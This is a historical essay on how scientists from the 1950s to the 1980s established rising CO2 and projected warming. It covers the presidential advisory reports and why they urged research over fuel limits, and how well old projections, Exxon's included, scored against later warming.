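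Revelle had studied seawater chemistry since the 1930s, and he saw that these figures did not settle the matter. When CO2 dissolves, most of it reacts with carbonate, a charged particle already in the water, to form bicarbonate:

CO₂ + CO₃²⁻ + H₂O → 2 HCO₃⁻.

Bicarbonate cannot evaporate, so the reaction makes room for more CO2. But in the figures Plass used, seawater holds only about a tenth as much carbonate as bicarbonate. As the water absorbs CO2, it uses up carbonate and becomes more acidic, and more of its carbon remains as dissolved gas, which can escape again. The sea stops taking up net CO2 once the pressure of the gas in the water matches its pressure in the air. Revelle calculated that the pressure in the water rises by about 10% for each 1% rise in the water's total carbon. So if the CO2 in the air rises by 10%, the surface water needs only about 1% more carbon to match it. Chemists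 call this resistance to change buffering.

A typical molecule of carbon dioxide in the air enters the sea within about a decade, but another usually comes out in its place. Scientists had mistaken this rate of exchange for the rate at which the sea removed surplus carbon dioxide from the air.

The surplus also stays near the surface. In 1955 the US Navy exploded a nuclear depth charge, and Revelle's team found the radioactive residue spread in sheets covering a hundred square kilometres but only a metre thick. Bolin and Eriksson assumed just the top 2% of the ocean mixes quickly with the air. If the whole ocean holds 60 times the air's carbon, that layer holds about 1.2 times as much as the air. Without buffering, the layer would take up 1.2 / 2.2, or 55%, of any added CO2. With buffering, its capacity is ten times smaller, and it takes up 0.12 / 1.12, or about 11%. The ocean can absorb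 most of the rest only as deep water reaches the surface. Over thousands of years the whole ocean could take up about six-sevenths by the same arithmetic, close to Högbom's five-sixths. His estimate was reasonable for the distant future, but not for a few decades of fast burning.

Chemists had published the necessary data in the 1930s. Nobody had done this calculation because the few people interested in CO2 and the sea wanted to explain the ice ages, so they had asked instead how much gas seawater releases when its temperature changes. Even Revelle gave the result little prominence. He taped the paragraph onto a draft that otherwise argued that the oceans had absorbed most of the CO2 from fuel, and few readers grasped its importance. Callendar cited the paper in 1958 but admitted he did not understand why the oceans were taking so little. Bolin and Eriksson explained the mechanism clearly,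 and for some years other scientists credited them with it.

### Keeling's measurements

None of this proved that CO2 was rising. Published readings ranged from under 200 parts per million near the North Pole to over 350 near the equator. A Scandinavian network of 15 stations, set up in the mid-1950s, found readings at some stations up to twice those at others. A leading authority thought it "almost hopeless" to get reliable estimates from measurements in limited areas. Most experts therefore saw no use for a very precise instrument. If the air really varied by a hundred parts per million, they needed measurements from many stations over many years, and ordinary chemical analysis was good enough for that. Their reasoning was correct, but the chemical methods had themselves caused much of the variation.

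Charles David Keeling, a young researcher in California, distrusted the published CO2 figures, though he later admitted in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2 Research* that he had "no more than a few hints" to go on. In 1955 he collected air in glass flasks, froze out the CO2 and measured it. He kept finding about 315 parts per million on sunny days, in forests, on beaches and on bare mountains.

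Early in 1956 Keeling had fifteen minutes with Harry Wexler, head of research at the US Weather Bureau. Keeling proposed to run an infrared gas analyser continuously on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano where the Bureau already had a hut. The manufacturer had designed the device for industry, did not claim it was accurate enough, and could not lend one for testing. Wexler agreed to back the plan with money he hoped to get from the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme starting in 1957. Most of the programme's planners thought the equipment unnecessary, and Rossby, who had helped start the Scandinavian work, was openly sceptical.

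Revelle hired Keeling and paid for a laboratory, but he wanted only a baseline that somebody could check in ten or twenty years. He put sampling from ships and aircraft first and would not sign Keeling's travel orders for Mauna Loa. Wexler finally sent another man, who started the analyser there in March 1958. The readings rose, then fell, and power failures interrupted them for weeks, so Keeling feared they would prove hopelessly erratic. In the second year the same pattern returned almost exactly, because northern plants were taking in CO2 as they grew in summer and giving it back in winter.

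In the north this seasonal swing was several times larger than any yearly rise. Antarctica had no detectable swing, so a small trend showed up sooner there. Keeling (1960), in *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere*, reported from about two years of samples that CO2 at the South Pole was rising by about 1.3 parts per million a year, or 0.4%. Fuel burning would have added 1.4 parts per million a year if all the CO2 it released had stayed in the air.

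Taken literally, the comparison meant the oceans were absorbing almost nothing. Keeling warned against this reading because a small change in plant growth could have hidden the oceans' effect for a year or two. By early 1962, with four years of data from Mauna Loa, he could tell that only about half of the CO2 from fuel was accumulating in the atmosphere. From 1959 to 1973, according to the National Academies, the concentration rose from 316.2 to 330.0 parts per million, equal to about 56% of emissions.

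The record almost ended soon after it began. The Antarctic station closed for lack of money, but Keeling kept Mauna Loa going with only a short gap. A break of several years would have hidden some of the detail that made the record useful. For example, Keeling and colleagues (1976) found that at both Mauna Loa and the South Pole, the rise in carbon dioxide had slowed in the mid-1960s and then sped up.

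### After the curve

After 1960 it became hard to deny that CO2 was rising, and after 1962 scientists knew roughly how much of each year's emissions stayed in the air. Callendar's critics had doubted both. But no one could tell from a record of CO2 how much warming would follow, or how much harm the warming would do.

Plass now put the warming much closer. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1959), written for Scientific American, he allowed for growing fuel use and calculated that the CO2 emitted by 2000 would warm the Earth by 3.6°F (2°C). The actual rise over the twentieth century was about 0.7°C. Forecasters who extend a growth curve, as some forecasters of advanced AI do, can predict a change too early as well as too late.

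The scientists who had shortened the timescale disagreed about whether it was alarming. In their 1957 paper, Revelle and Suess called the burning of fossil fuels a "large scale geophysical experiment". Revelle meant this as an opportunity for research, though it now sounds like a warning, and in 1966 he still recommended "more curiosity than apprehension". Bolin told the New York Times that the effect on climate "might be radical". The Russian climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated in 1962 that industrial growth could bring drastic warming within about a century, but few people took notice.

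The rise in CO2 was no longer in dispute, but the timing of serious harm was still so uncertain that experts could place it in almost any century. In 1970 the climatologist Helmut Landsberg estimated that if CO2 kept rising at its current rate, the world would warm by at most 2°C over 400 years, which he said "can hardly be called cataclysmic". Two years later the meteorologist J. S. Sawyer correctly predicted 0.6°C of warming by 2000, but saw "no immediate cause for alarm".

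## What US presidents and panels were told, and why they waited, 1965–1983

Scientists warned an American president about CO2 several years before Landsberg and Sawyer played down its danger. Over the eighteen years after that warning, advisers returned to the subject repeatedly and grew surer that the world would warm. They asked for research, and hardly any of them asked the government to burn less fuel. The government funded the research unevenly while it planned to burn far more coal.

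### Johnson's science advisers, 1965

The President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists who advised the White House, examined CO2 as part of a large study of pollution. DeSmog (2024) describes a memo of 30 July 1965 in which Donald Hornig, the committee's chairman, told President Lyndon Johnson's chief domestic adviser that one subpanel was looking at the "greenhouse" effect. Revelle chaired the subpanel, and Keeling was one of its four other members. Their findings were published that November as an appendix to the committee's report, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965). Physics Today calls the appendix the first official warning from scientists to policy-makers.

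Revelle's group had five years of Keeling's measurements, which showed CO2 rising by 0.23% a year. They expected the level in 2000 to be about 25% higher than in the nineteenth century. Using a calculation by the meteorologist Fritz Möller, they put the resulting warming at between 0.6°C and 4°C. The lower figure assumed that water vapour in the air would stay constant, and the higher one that it would increase as the air warmed. Doubling the CO2 would cause about three times as much warming, or roughly 2–12°C. The group thought Möller had probably overestimated the warming because he had left out convection. They wrote that nobody could yet make "a useful prediction" of the size or nature of the change.

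The world had cooled by about 0.1°C between 1940 and 1960, even though more than 40% of the CO2 increase from fuel occurred in those years. The group inferred that other influences on climate were at least partly masking the effect of CO2. They also estimated that the Antarctic ice cap would take 4,000 years to melt on one assumption and 400 on another.

Revelle's group projected that by 2000 CO2 would be 14–30% above its nineteenth-century level. The actual rise was about 30%, at the top of their range. RenewEconomy's *A 50th anniversary few remember* calls the projection on-target because CO2 rose by 15.5% between 1965 and 2000, but that figure uses a later baseline than the group did.

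The group asked for several more decades of CO2 measurements, more study of how the ocean and plants remove the gas, and worldwide monitoring of the stratosphere. They hoped computer models would give useful predictions within two or three years. Because the changes "could be deleterious from the point of view of human beings", they also wanted the government to explore ways to cool the planet. One idea was to scatter small reflective particles over the sea at perhaps $100 per square mile. Changing the Earth's reflectivity by 1% might cost $500 million a year. They did not suggest burning less coal or oil. According to Climate Files' *1965 President's Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*, the full report did propose special taxes on polluters, but Revelle's group did not apply the idea to CO2.

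Johnson published the report and asked government departments how they could act on its recommendations. His covering letter was about pollution in general. Some of the CO2 research went ahead. Keeling's measurements continued, and Syukuro Manabe, a government modeller whose early work the group had cited, helped produce the 1967 calculation that predicted a few degrees of warming. Revelle's group had asked mainly for measurements and models, so it is hard to say that Johnson rejected its advice.

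### Coal and the memo to Carter, 1977

In 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States, and for the rest of the decade American politicians worried about depending on imported oil. The country had vast reserves of coal. In a letter to a colleague in March 1975, the physicist Michael MacCracken warned that the federal energy research agency and electricity executives wanted coal to be the nation's main source of energy for the next century. He urged the agency to consider CO2 in its plans for the next generation. The American Institute of Physics' *Climate Change in the 1970s*, an online exhibit of the atmospheric scientist William Elliott's papers, credits the letter with helping to start a federal research programme on CO2, which ran from 1978 to 1981.

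Peterson's (2008) review found that greenhouse warming dominated the scientific papers of 1965–1979, so an official who consulted climate scientists would mostly have heard about warming, even though some journalists were predicting an ice age. In 1977, James Liverman of the energy research agency told the White House budget office that his colleagues thought CO2 was highly likely to affect the global environment more seriously than almost any other human activity.

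That July, President Jimmy Carter received a one-page memo from his science adviser, the geophysicist Frank Press. In *Release of Fossil CO2 and the Possibility of a Catastrophic Climate Change*, Press (1977) wrote that CO2 was 12% above its pre-industrial level and might reach 1.5 to 2 times that level within 60 years, which would warm the Earth by 0.5°C to 5°C. A rise of 5°C would exceed the normal swing between an ice age and a warm period, which takes tens of thousands of years, and crops might fail on a large scale. Press thought the matter urgent because countries change fuels slowly. The effects would become evident not long after 2000, and the situation "could grow out of control" before new energy sources made any difference. The CO2 would then take a thousand years to clear.

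His advice was milder than his description of the danger. He wanted a response "neither complacent nor panicky", and he told Carter that the evidence did not justify emergency limits on fossil fuels in the near term. He advised Carter to take CO2 into account in long-term energy strategy and prepare to use more nuclear power. He also wanted the government to pay for basic research on solar and other renewable energy, as insurance against relying too much on nuclear power.

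James Schlesinger, who became the first secretary of energy that summer, attached a note to the memo. He thought the policy implications were "still too uncertain to warrant Presidential involvement and policy initiatives", according to Deceleration.

Schlesinger was right about the uncertainty. Warming of 0.5°C might pass almost unnoticed, while 5°C would transform the planet. But Press's proposals did not depend on knowing how much warming there would be. Research on alternatives to oil was worth having whatever CO2 did, because the country wanted to import less oil anyway. Schlesinger's objection also did not answer Press's argument about timing. If changing fuels takes decades, a government that waits until the effects are obvious will act too late.

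The National Academy of Sciences made the same point about timing later that month, when it published *Energy and Climate*, a study by a panel under Revelle. In a public statement also quoted by Deceleration, the Academy said that moving from one major energy source to another would take "several decades". But the National Academies' *Overview and Recommendations*, the opening part of the study, said that reliable estimates of the climatic changes "could very well require decades" too. If both estimates were right, a government that waited for reliable predictions before changing fuels would finish the change perhaps half a century later. The panel nonetheless recommended research. An Exxon employee's summary, reproduced in Climate Files' *1977 Exxon Memo About DOE Environmental Advisory Committee Subgroup Studying CO2 Effects*, highlights the panel's "profound uncertainties" and its call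 for a worldwide research effort.

Carter's domestic policy adviser, Stuart Eizenstat, later told the Guardian that the president had conflicting goals. CleanTechnica's *The 1977 Climate Memo That Could Have Changed The Course Of History* (2022) reports that Carter was encouraging conservation but also more domestic oil and gas, because alternative energy was in its infancy and dependence on foreign oil was dangerous. Press's memo had not asked for less coal, so Carter could have accepted all of it without changing history as much as that title suggests. Press did get the research he asked for. He was already planning a national climate research programme with budget officials, and Congress passed a National Climate Act the following year.

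### JASON and Charney, 1979

*Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, by Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010), reconstructs the next few years from letters and committee minutes. All three have a personal interest in the story because they are family of William Nierenberg, the physicist who chaired the Academy's 1983 study of CO2. Nicolas Nierenberg is his son, Victoria Tschinkel is his daughter, and Walter Tschinkel is his son-in-law.

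JASON, a select group of scientists, many of them physicists, met each year, usually to work on defence problems. In the spring of 1977 some of its members held a two-day meeting at a climate research centre in Colorado and then built their own climate model, which no agency had requested. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald, who had belonged to the science advisory committee in 1965, led the work, and William Nierenberg was a co-author. In their 1979 report, they predicted that doubling the CO2 would warm the world by 2–3°C, with about 10°C at the poles and only 0.7°C at the equator. They did not call for action, writing that the uncertainties were so great that "now is not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions" against rising CO2.

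Climate specialists distrusted the physicists' model because they thought it was too simple and because they felt that climate was their territory. The territorial objection was disciplinary gatekeeping, but the technical one was fair, since a model simpler than the ones specialists used might have left out something important. The distrust caused little delay, because a panel of specialists that MacDonald had helped bring about reached a similar answer within months.

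He did so by writing an article in the Washington Post against federal subsidies for synthetic fuel. The article caught the attention of Senator Abraham Ribicoff, whom the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had recently warned about CO2. Ribicoff asked the Academy for guidance, and the Academy turned to Jule Charney, a meteorologist at MIT. Time was short, so Charney's group, which included Bolin, examined only how well anyone could estimate the effect of CO2 on climate.

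They estimated that a doubling of CO2 would eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Besides averaging the models, they looked for a reason to disbelieve them, and reported that they could not find "any overlooked or underestimated physical effects" that would make the warming negligible. They also thought the ocean might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by several decades. Such a delay makes it dangerous to wait for visible proof, because by the time people can measure the warming clearly, the air already contains enough CO2 to cause a good deal more. Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's Climate Research Board, warned in the foreword that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late.

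Neither Suomi nor Charney's group recommended a policy, and the group considered the social consequences outside its expertise. The journal Science titled its article "Gloomsday Predictions Have No Fault", and the New York Times, according to AIP, mentioned the report deep on an inside page. In October, members of the Climate Research Board complained of "hurried and irregular procedures" and objected that people were treating the report as the board's official position.

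The White House science office had asked the Academy for another study before anyone in the office had examined Charney's. It particularly wanted to know how far off the problem was. Charney's group had estimated how much the Earth would eventually warm, but not when.

### Synthetic fuel and the Energy Security Act

In July 1979 Carter proposed spending $88 billion to make liquid fuel from coal and shale. The plan would have reduced oil imports, but synthetic fuel releases more CO2 than the fuels it was meant to replace. MacDonald wrote to the Academy's president that the government should understand the long-term consequences before it committed so much money.

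The ecologist George Woodwell raised the matter with Ruth Clusen, an assistant secretary of energy. Clusen had estimated that making one or two million barrels of synthetic fuel a day would add about 1% to the CO2 from all other sources worldwide in 1990, and called the addition insignificant. It was small compared with the growth many forecasters then expected. They assumed that fuel use would grow by 4.3% a year, which would raise world emissions by 1% every three months. But an official could excuse almost any single project on the same grounds. If Carter had dropped the programme, the benefit would have been spread across the world as slightly less warming decades later, while Americans would have lost a domestic supply of fuel in the middle of an energy crisis.

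Coal had support throughout the administration. In a 1980 article on coal and ecology, Barbara Blum, deputy head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wrote that government policy was to triple coal use by 1995. She discussed acid rain and water quality but never mentioned CO2.

That spring the Academy asked the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling to lead a small group on the economic and social side of the problem. Revelle, Woodwell, William Nierenberg and the climate modeller Joseph Smagorinsky also took part. They expected CO2 to raise "exceedingly difficult and divisive policy questions", most of which nobody yet knew enough to answer. They recommended no policy, explaining that "we believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

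Press, who had written in 1977 of a possible catastrophe, now tried to prevent public alarm. On 14 April 1980 he wrote angrily to Gus Speth at the Council on Environmental Quality, another White House office, about a draft report on CO2 that he thought exaggerated the danger and underplayed the uncertainty. He said that causing widespread concern about hazards still "so speculative and uncertain" was "a serious disservice to the public" at a time of "great national trauma" over energy, inflation and foreign affairs. As All Our Yesterdays' *CO2 Newsletter, Vol. 1, no. 2* points out, the Charney report had not stopped him from making this argument. The council revised its report and did not publish it until January 1981, well after Congress had voted on synthetic fuel.

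The scientific case was stronger in 1980 than in 1977, so new evidence cannot explain why Press sounded more doubtful. The energy programme is a likelier explanation, and Nierenberg and colleagues think the White House feared that CO2 would stall its legislation. But Press may not have changed his mind much. His earlier memo was private advice, and even there he opposed emergency action. In January 1980 he had asked the Academy whether it would study the economic and political effects of climate change. Perhaps he took CO2 seriously as a research subject and objected only when people might use it to argue publicly against synthetic fuel.

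Carter signed the Energy Security Act in June 1980. It created a corporation to encourage production of two million barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1992. To satisfy Senator Ribicoff and others, it also ordered the National Academy of Sciences to study how this fuel and other sources would affect CO2 levels, and what the economic, physical, climatic and social effects would be. Congress allowed three years for the study, so it agreed to subsidise the fuel before finding out what effects it might have.

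Some of the scientists most worried about CO2 would have accepted that order of events. The geochemist Wallace Broecker, who had served in Revelle's group in 1965, told Senator Paul Tsongas in 1980 that more CO2 would cause a large environmental change, noticeable everywhere on the planet. Yet he advised that the question "should not become an immediate ingredient in energy policy decisions". As far as he knew, nobody had seriously tried to model how ice sheets would respond to warmer poles, and he expected much better rainfall estimates in five or ten years. He wanted the greatest possible research effort because he thought only that could make a case strong enough to justify laws limiting coal. Participants at an international meeting in Villach, Austria, likewise found potentially serious effects but thought it premature to plan for controlling CO2.

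Elliott was more pessimistic about research. In a private letter from about 1977, he predicted that people would not accept a lower standard of living to prevent a few degrees of warming in 50 years, and that no politician would support drastic measures while there was no substitute for fossil fuel. If he was right, cheap alternatives would have mattered much more than better forecasts, and the research on solar and other energy that Press had proposed might have helped to supply them.

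Everyone who justified waiting by the prospect of learning more had a reason to fund the research promptly, but the government failed to do so. The White House science office provided $250,000 to start the Academy's study but did not authorise the rest before Carter left office, and the committee suspended most of its work for almost a year. Early in 1981 Ronald Reagan's new administration sharply cut the Energy Department's CO2 programme. William Nierenberg lobbied Congress and the White House for the rest of the study's money, which the science office approved that June. Waiting to learn more, as in the economists' formal case for delay, makes sense only if someone pays for the research, so the funding delays and cuts of 1980–81 are harder to defend than the decision not to restrict coal.

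### Two reports in one week, October 1983

The Academy published its nearly 500-page study, *Changing Climate*, in October 1983. Individual specialists or small groups wrote the chapters, and a synthesis of about 90 pages gave the committee's shared conclusions.

The economists William Nordhaus of Yale and Gary Yohe wrote the chapter on future emissions. Many earlier forecasters had assumed that emissions would keep growing by 4.3% a year, which would double the CO2 in the atmosphere by 2035. Nordhaus and Yohe chose low, medium and high values for population growth, economic growth, the ease of replacing fossil fuels and other uncertain quantities. They ran a model with many combinations of these values to estimate how likely each level of CO2 was and how high a carbon tax would have to be to make a difference. In their average case, CO2 reached 600 parts per million, roughly a doubling,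 in about 2070, which gave governments about 35 more years than the earlier forecasts had.

Several of the natural scientists also found less cause for immediate alarm than earlier writers had:

- Revelle expected the sea to rise by about 70 centimetres over the next century, compared with 144–217 centimetres in earlier studies. A workshop he chaired concluded that the West Antarctic ice sheet was highly unlikely to disappear in less than 200 years, though he thought the sea might rise much faster in later centuries.
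- Paul Waggoner foresaw no harm to American farming in the near future, except perhaps a shortage of water for irrigation.
- A panel under Gunter Weller could not yet attribute any observed warming to CO2. If the pre-industrial level was well below 300 parts per million and nothing else had interfered, the panel thought climate sensitivity must be under about 3°C to fit the temperature record.

Weller's second condition was a weak point. Airborne particles had offset some of the warming, so the record made the climate look less sensitive than it was. The synthesis nevertheless judged the lower part of the usual 1.5–4.5°C range more probable. The modern best estimate is 3°C, the middle of that range.

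The committee could not agree on whether the land was releasing or absorbing carbon. Woodwell believed that clearing forests released between 1.8 and 4.7 billion tonnes a year, while others thought the land might be absorbing carbon on balance. In the final text, the committee settled on a release of about 2 billion tonnes. Woodwell later admitted that he was wrong. Even if he had been right, his high figure would not have been a reason for alarm, because it would have meant that a smaller share of the carbon released was staying in the air than scientists supposed, and that CO2 would rise more slowly in future.

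Schelling alone wrote the chapter on welfare and policy. He considered engineering defences against the sea, migration, and the policies a government might choose. He stressed that the world and its problems might be very different in fifty or a hundred years, which made it hard to know how much harm a given amount of warming would do to the people alive then.

In the preface, William Nierenberg called for "concern, but not panic". The committee wanted more research, including on alternative fuels, but no immediate change in energy policy. But it also warned, "We may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined." By then the synthetic fuel programme that had prompted the study was dead, so the committee no longer had to advise whether to proceed with it.

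Two days before *Changing Climate* came out, the EPA published *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, by Stephen Seidel and Dale Keyes. They forecast that CO2 would double by 2060 and that the world would warm by 2°C by around 2040 and by more than 5°C by 2100. They expected the sea to rise 48 to 380 centimetres by 2100. Smagorinsky, who had written the Academy's chapter on climate models, accused the agency of being "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers". Yet the two reports' doubling dates were only about ten years apart, and Revelle's estimate of 70 centimetres for sea-level rise fell within the EPA's range.

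The two studies also led to similar advice. Seidel and Keyes found that only a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would make much difference, limiting the warming to 3.5°C instead of 5°C. They rejected the ban as economically and politically infeasible, and recommended more research on climate sensitivity and on adapting to a warmer world. The ban would have prevented almost a third of the warming, so rejecting it was a political judgement that did not follow from the climate forecast.

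Reagan's White House reacted badly to the EPA report and used *Changing Climate*, which was less alarming, to argue that the EPA's warnings were overblown. Both official studies expected substantial warming and advised against restricting fuel for the present.

### The dispute over the chairman

The historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell criticized *Changing Climate* in a 2008 article, *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss*. They argue that by 1980 scientists were approaching a consensus for action to limit CO2, and that William Nierenberg used his position to undermine it. They say he believed people would adapt to whatever happened, so he did not consider CO2 an important problem. They connect his appointment with his conservative politics and his place on Reagan's transition team.

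The three historians write that he repeatedly suggested at committee meetings that warming was not a serious concern, and then relied on the two economists for his arguments. Schelling treated the coming changes as "beyond the lifetimes of contemporary decision-makers", a view the historians say the physical scientists did not share. The historians say the synthesis mainly gave the economists' view, misrepresented the scientific chapters and chose the most reassuring interpretation wherever there was doubt. Their examples include climate sensitivity and Revelle's warning about West Antarctica. They also say the committee ignored a severe review by the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who thought the draft gave the impression of "let's cool it". They conclude that this was the Academy's first major climate report to challenge the emerging consensus.

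Nierenberg and colleagues dispute nearly all of this. They found that Suomi had asked the chairman to lead the Academy's work on CO2 in October 1979, a year before Reagan's election. The panel included economists because Congress had required an economic assessment. They trace one damaging quotation, in which the chairman calls CO2 "not particularly different" from other disturbances, to a memo about the difficulty of forecasting climate. At the one meeting the critics cite as evidence that he tried to play down warming, he called the reassuring theory under discussion speculative.

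They also deny that the synthesis distorted the chapters. Jesse Ausubel, a staff member, wrote the synthesis, and the chairman did some editing. The lower estimate of sensitivity came from Weller's panel. The summary took its sea-level forecast from Revelle, and the first thirteen of its twenty-one paragraphs were entirely about science. All but two of the outside reviewers thought the draft was well balanced. One of the two, Weinberg, wanted a stronger warning and a plea for nuclear power. The other complained that the committee had missed a chance to calm people down. John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, wrote in 2007 that he would never have released the report over a member's explicit objections.

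The documents support the family on most points of fact, including the date of the appointment, the wording of the law and the context of the quotations, all of which anyone can check in the archives. They are also evidence against a consensus for action. The JASON physicists, Schelling's group, the Villach meeting, Broecker and even the EPA all stopped short of recommending limits on fuel. MacDonald and Woodwell opposed synthetic fuel, but they were only two individuals. By 1980 many scientists agreed that the Earth would probably warm, and the synthesis did not contradict this.

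The chairman's influence on tone and emphasis is harder to judge from the documents. Minutes seldom record unspoken disagreement. Nierenberg and colleagues could not find the exact draft that the reviewers read, or the committee's reply to them, so nobody can trace which criticisms changed the text. Perry was recalling events from 24 years earlier. The preface reports "no major dissents", but the chairman wrote it. It also states that the members felt unable to judge the details of one another's chapters, so they endorsed the synthesis only at a general level.

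The minutes of March 1982 fit neither account well. The committee agreed then that "talk about mitigation is premature", and one member was relieved to hear that Schelling's chapter would make no recommendations. Evidently the committee shared this view, and the chairman did not slip it into the final text. But the draft chapters were not finished until the following spring, so the committee had ruled out near-term limits on CO2 a year before it had the full assessment. It did suggest controlling the other greenhouse gases as a more practical place to start. Nierenberg and colleagues call this recommendation overlooked, and note that it became a focus of the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference.

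## What oil companies knew, and how well old projections did

In July 1977, the same month Press wrote to Carter about CO2, the Exxon scientist James Black privately briefed his company's management committee on the subject. One of his graphs showed CO2 making the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Outsiders learned of such briefings in 2015, when journalists published reports based on Exxon papers from the 1970s and 1980s. People have argued ever since about what the company knew, but the papers prove that managers heard the warning. Researchers have compared the company's projections with the warming that followed to find out how good the managers' information was.

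### Scoring an old projection

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. Each gave future temperatures and the CO2 levels they were based on. The simplest test fits a straight line to the projected temperatures from the year of publication onwards, fits another to the measured temperatures, and compares the slopes. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations by this test, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the slopes included zero.

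A model with perfect physics can fail this test, because its author also has to guess how much fuel people will burn. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how much warming each model produced for a given push. Climate scientists call the push radiative forcing. It is the change in the Earth's heat balance, in watts per square metre, that added gases and other influences cause. For CO2 alone, if the concentration rises from C₀ to C, the forcing is about

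ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀).

Doubling the CO2 gives 3.7 watts per square metre, so the warming per doubling that a projection implies is

3.7 × ΔT / ΔF,

where ΔT is the projected warming. Suppose a model assumed that CO2 would rise from 340 to 410 parts per million and projected 0.7°C of warming. The forcing is 1.0 watt per square metre, and the implied response is 2.6°C per doubling. This is lower than climate sensitivity, because the ocean has not finished warming. The same division, using measured temperatures and an estimate of all human influences on the heat balance, gives the real world's response. On this test 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

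Passing or failing is a crude verdict, so the researchers also gave each projection a skill score. In simplified form,

skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of a forecast of no change).

If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade and a model projected 0.25°C, the error is 0.05°C. That is a quarter of the 0.20°C error from a forecast of no change, so the projection's skill is 75%. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that gives more than twice the true warming scores below zero. The standard is not very demanding, since in a warming world almost any forecast of moderate warming is more accurate than a forecast of none. The 17 projections averaged 69%, with or without the correction for forcing.

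The projections NASA climate scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 show why the correction matters. Hansen called the middle of his three scenarios "perhaps the most plausible". It overestimated later warming by about 54% and scored 48%. But Hansen had assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, mainly because he expected more methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model's response was only about a fifth too strong, and its corrected score is 79%.

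The correction can also show that a projection was right by luck. Several models from the early 1970s projected the right temperatures because two mistakes cancelled out. In these models, the air warmed at once, without the ocean slowing it down, which made the response too strong. The models also left out every influence except CO2, which made the forcing too weak.

### Exxon's sixteen projections

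Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, applied these tests to the company. They searched 32 internal documents written between 1977 and 2002 and 72 scientific papers that company employees had written or co-written. Seven internal memos and five papers contained a total of 16 usable projections. Exxon's scientists had produced 12 of these with models they had built or run, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

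Between 63% and 83% of the projections were consistent with later warming, depending on how one counts them. Ten of the 16 (63%) passed the simple comparison of temperatures. Some graphs contained several projections for different CO2 levels, and counting each graph or table once gives ten of 12 (83%). After the correction for forcing, 75% passed on either count. The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19 ± 0.03°C for 18 academic and government projections. The average skill of all 16 was 67% on both measures. The company's own models averaged 72%, or 75% after the correction.

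Individual scores varied much more than the averages suggest:

| Projection | Skill on temperature alone | Skill corrected for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 19% | 42% |
| Broecker, 1975 | 85% | 72% |
| Black's briefing to Exxon, 1977 | −22% | −49% |
| Exxon planning study, 1982 | 82% | 37% |
| Hoffert and Flannery (Exxon), 1985, middle case | 99% | 89% |
| Hansen, 1988, high emissions | 38% | 81% |
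| Hansen, 1988, middle case | 48% | 79% |
| Hansen, 1988, low emissions | 66% | 28% |

The projection that Black showed to Exxon's managers in 1977 was the least accurate. It predicted more than twice the warming that occurred, so a forecast of no change would have been closer. Black was right to expect warming and to reject the idea of a coming ice age, but the managers got a poor estimate of how fast the world would warm.

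By 1982 the company had a better projection. A briefing marked proprietary and circulated widely among managers included a graph from the company's own planning department, which has since become the best-known item in the files. Its score of 82% was partly luck, however. Correcting for forcing cuts the score to 37%, so errors in the assumed forcing and in the response to it must have partly cancelled, as they did in the models of the early 1970s.

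Seven of the 16 projections also came from a single model that Exxon's scientists used in 1985, so the set provides fewer than 16 independent tests.

Exxon's scientists made other good predictions. In ten internal reports and one paper from 1979 to 1985, they estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural fluctuations. The middle estimate was the year 2000, give or take five years, and in 1995 the IPCC announced that it had detected a human influence. Their estimates of how much carbon people could burn between 2015 and 2100 without exceeding 2°C ran from 251 to 716 billion tonnes. That range contains a recent one of 442–651 billion, but is more than twice as wide.

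Supran and colleagues conclude that Exxon knew as much as academic and government scientists did. Two of the three disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. Anyone can repeat their calculations from public documents, and the scores support the conclusion. But the conclusion also means Exxon had no great secret. The US Department of Energy published the company's highest-scoring projection in a 1985 volume. The Academy's 1983 committee had science of about the same quality, and it recommended no limits on fuel. The charge against Exxon therefore depends on what it later told the public.

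### What a reader in 1980 could tell

An official in 1980 could not have known which climate projections from the 1970s would prove accurate. Hausfather and colleagues later scored seven of them, but needed temperatures up to at least 2000 to score each one. Six scored between 67% and 91%. The seventh, by Rasool and Schneider, appeared in the journal Science and gave far too little warming. The temperature record available in 1980 was little help either, because many scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades.

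The official did have other ways to judge the projections. In 1975 Schneider published a review of why estimates of CO2 warming differed so much, and in 1979 Charney's group looked for a flaw in the main models and found none. A careful reader could have set aside the lowest projection and expected the world to warm. Choosing between 0.1°C and 0.3°C per decade was much harder because it required a forecast of fuel use as well as a climate model, and most of the old projections overestimated future CO2.

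Even an accurate projection does not reliably show who deserved to be believed. Broecker's 1975 projection scored 85%, yet in 2017 he published an article called *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons*. The sample is also somewhat selective. Vague warnings cannot be scored, and the earliest projection in the test dates from 1970, so Plass's 1959 overestimate does not count against the field.

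### Organised doubt after 1988

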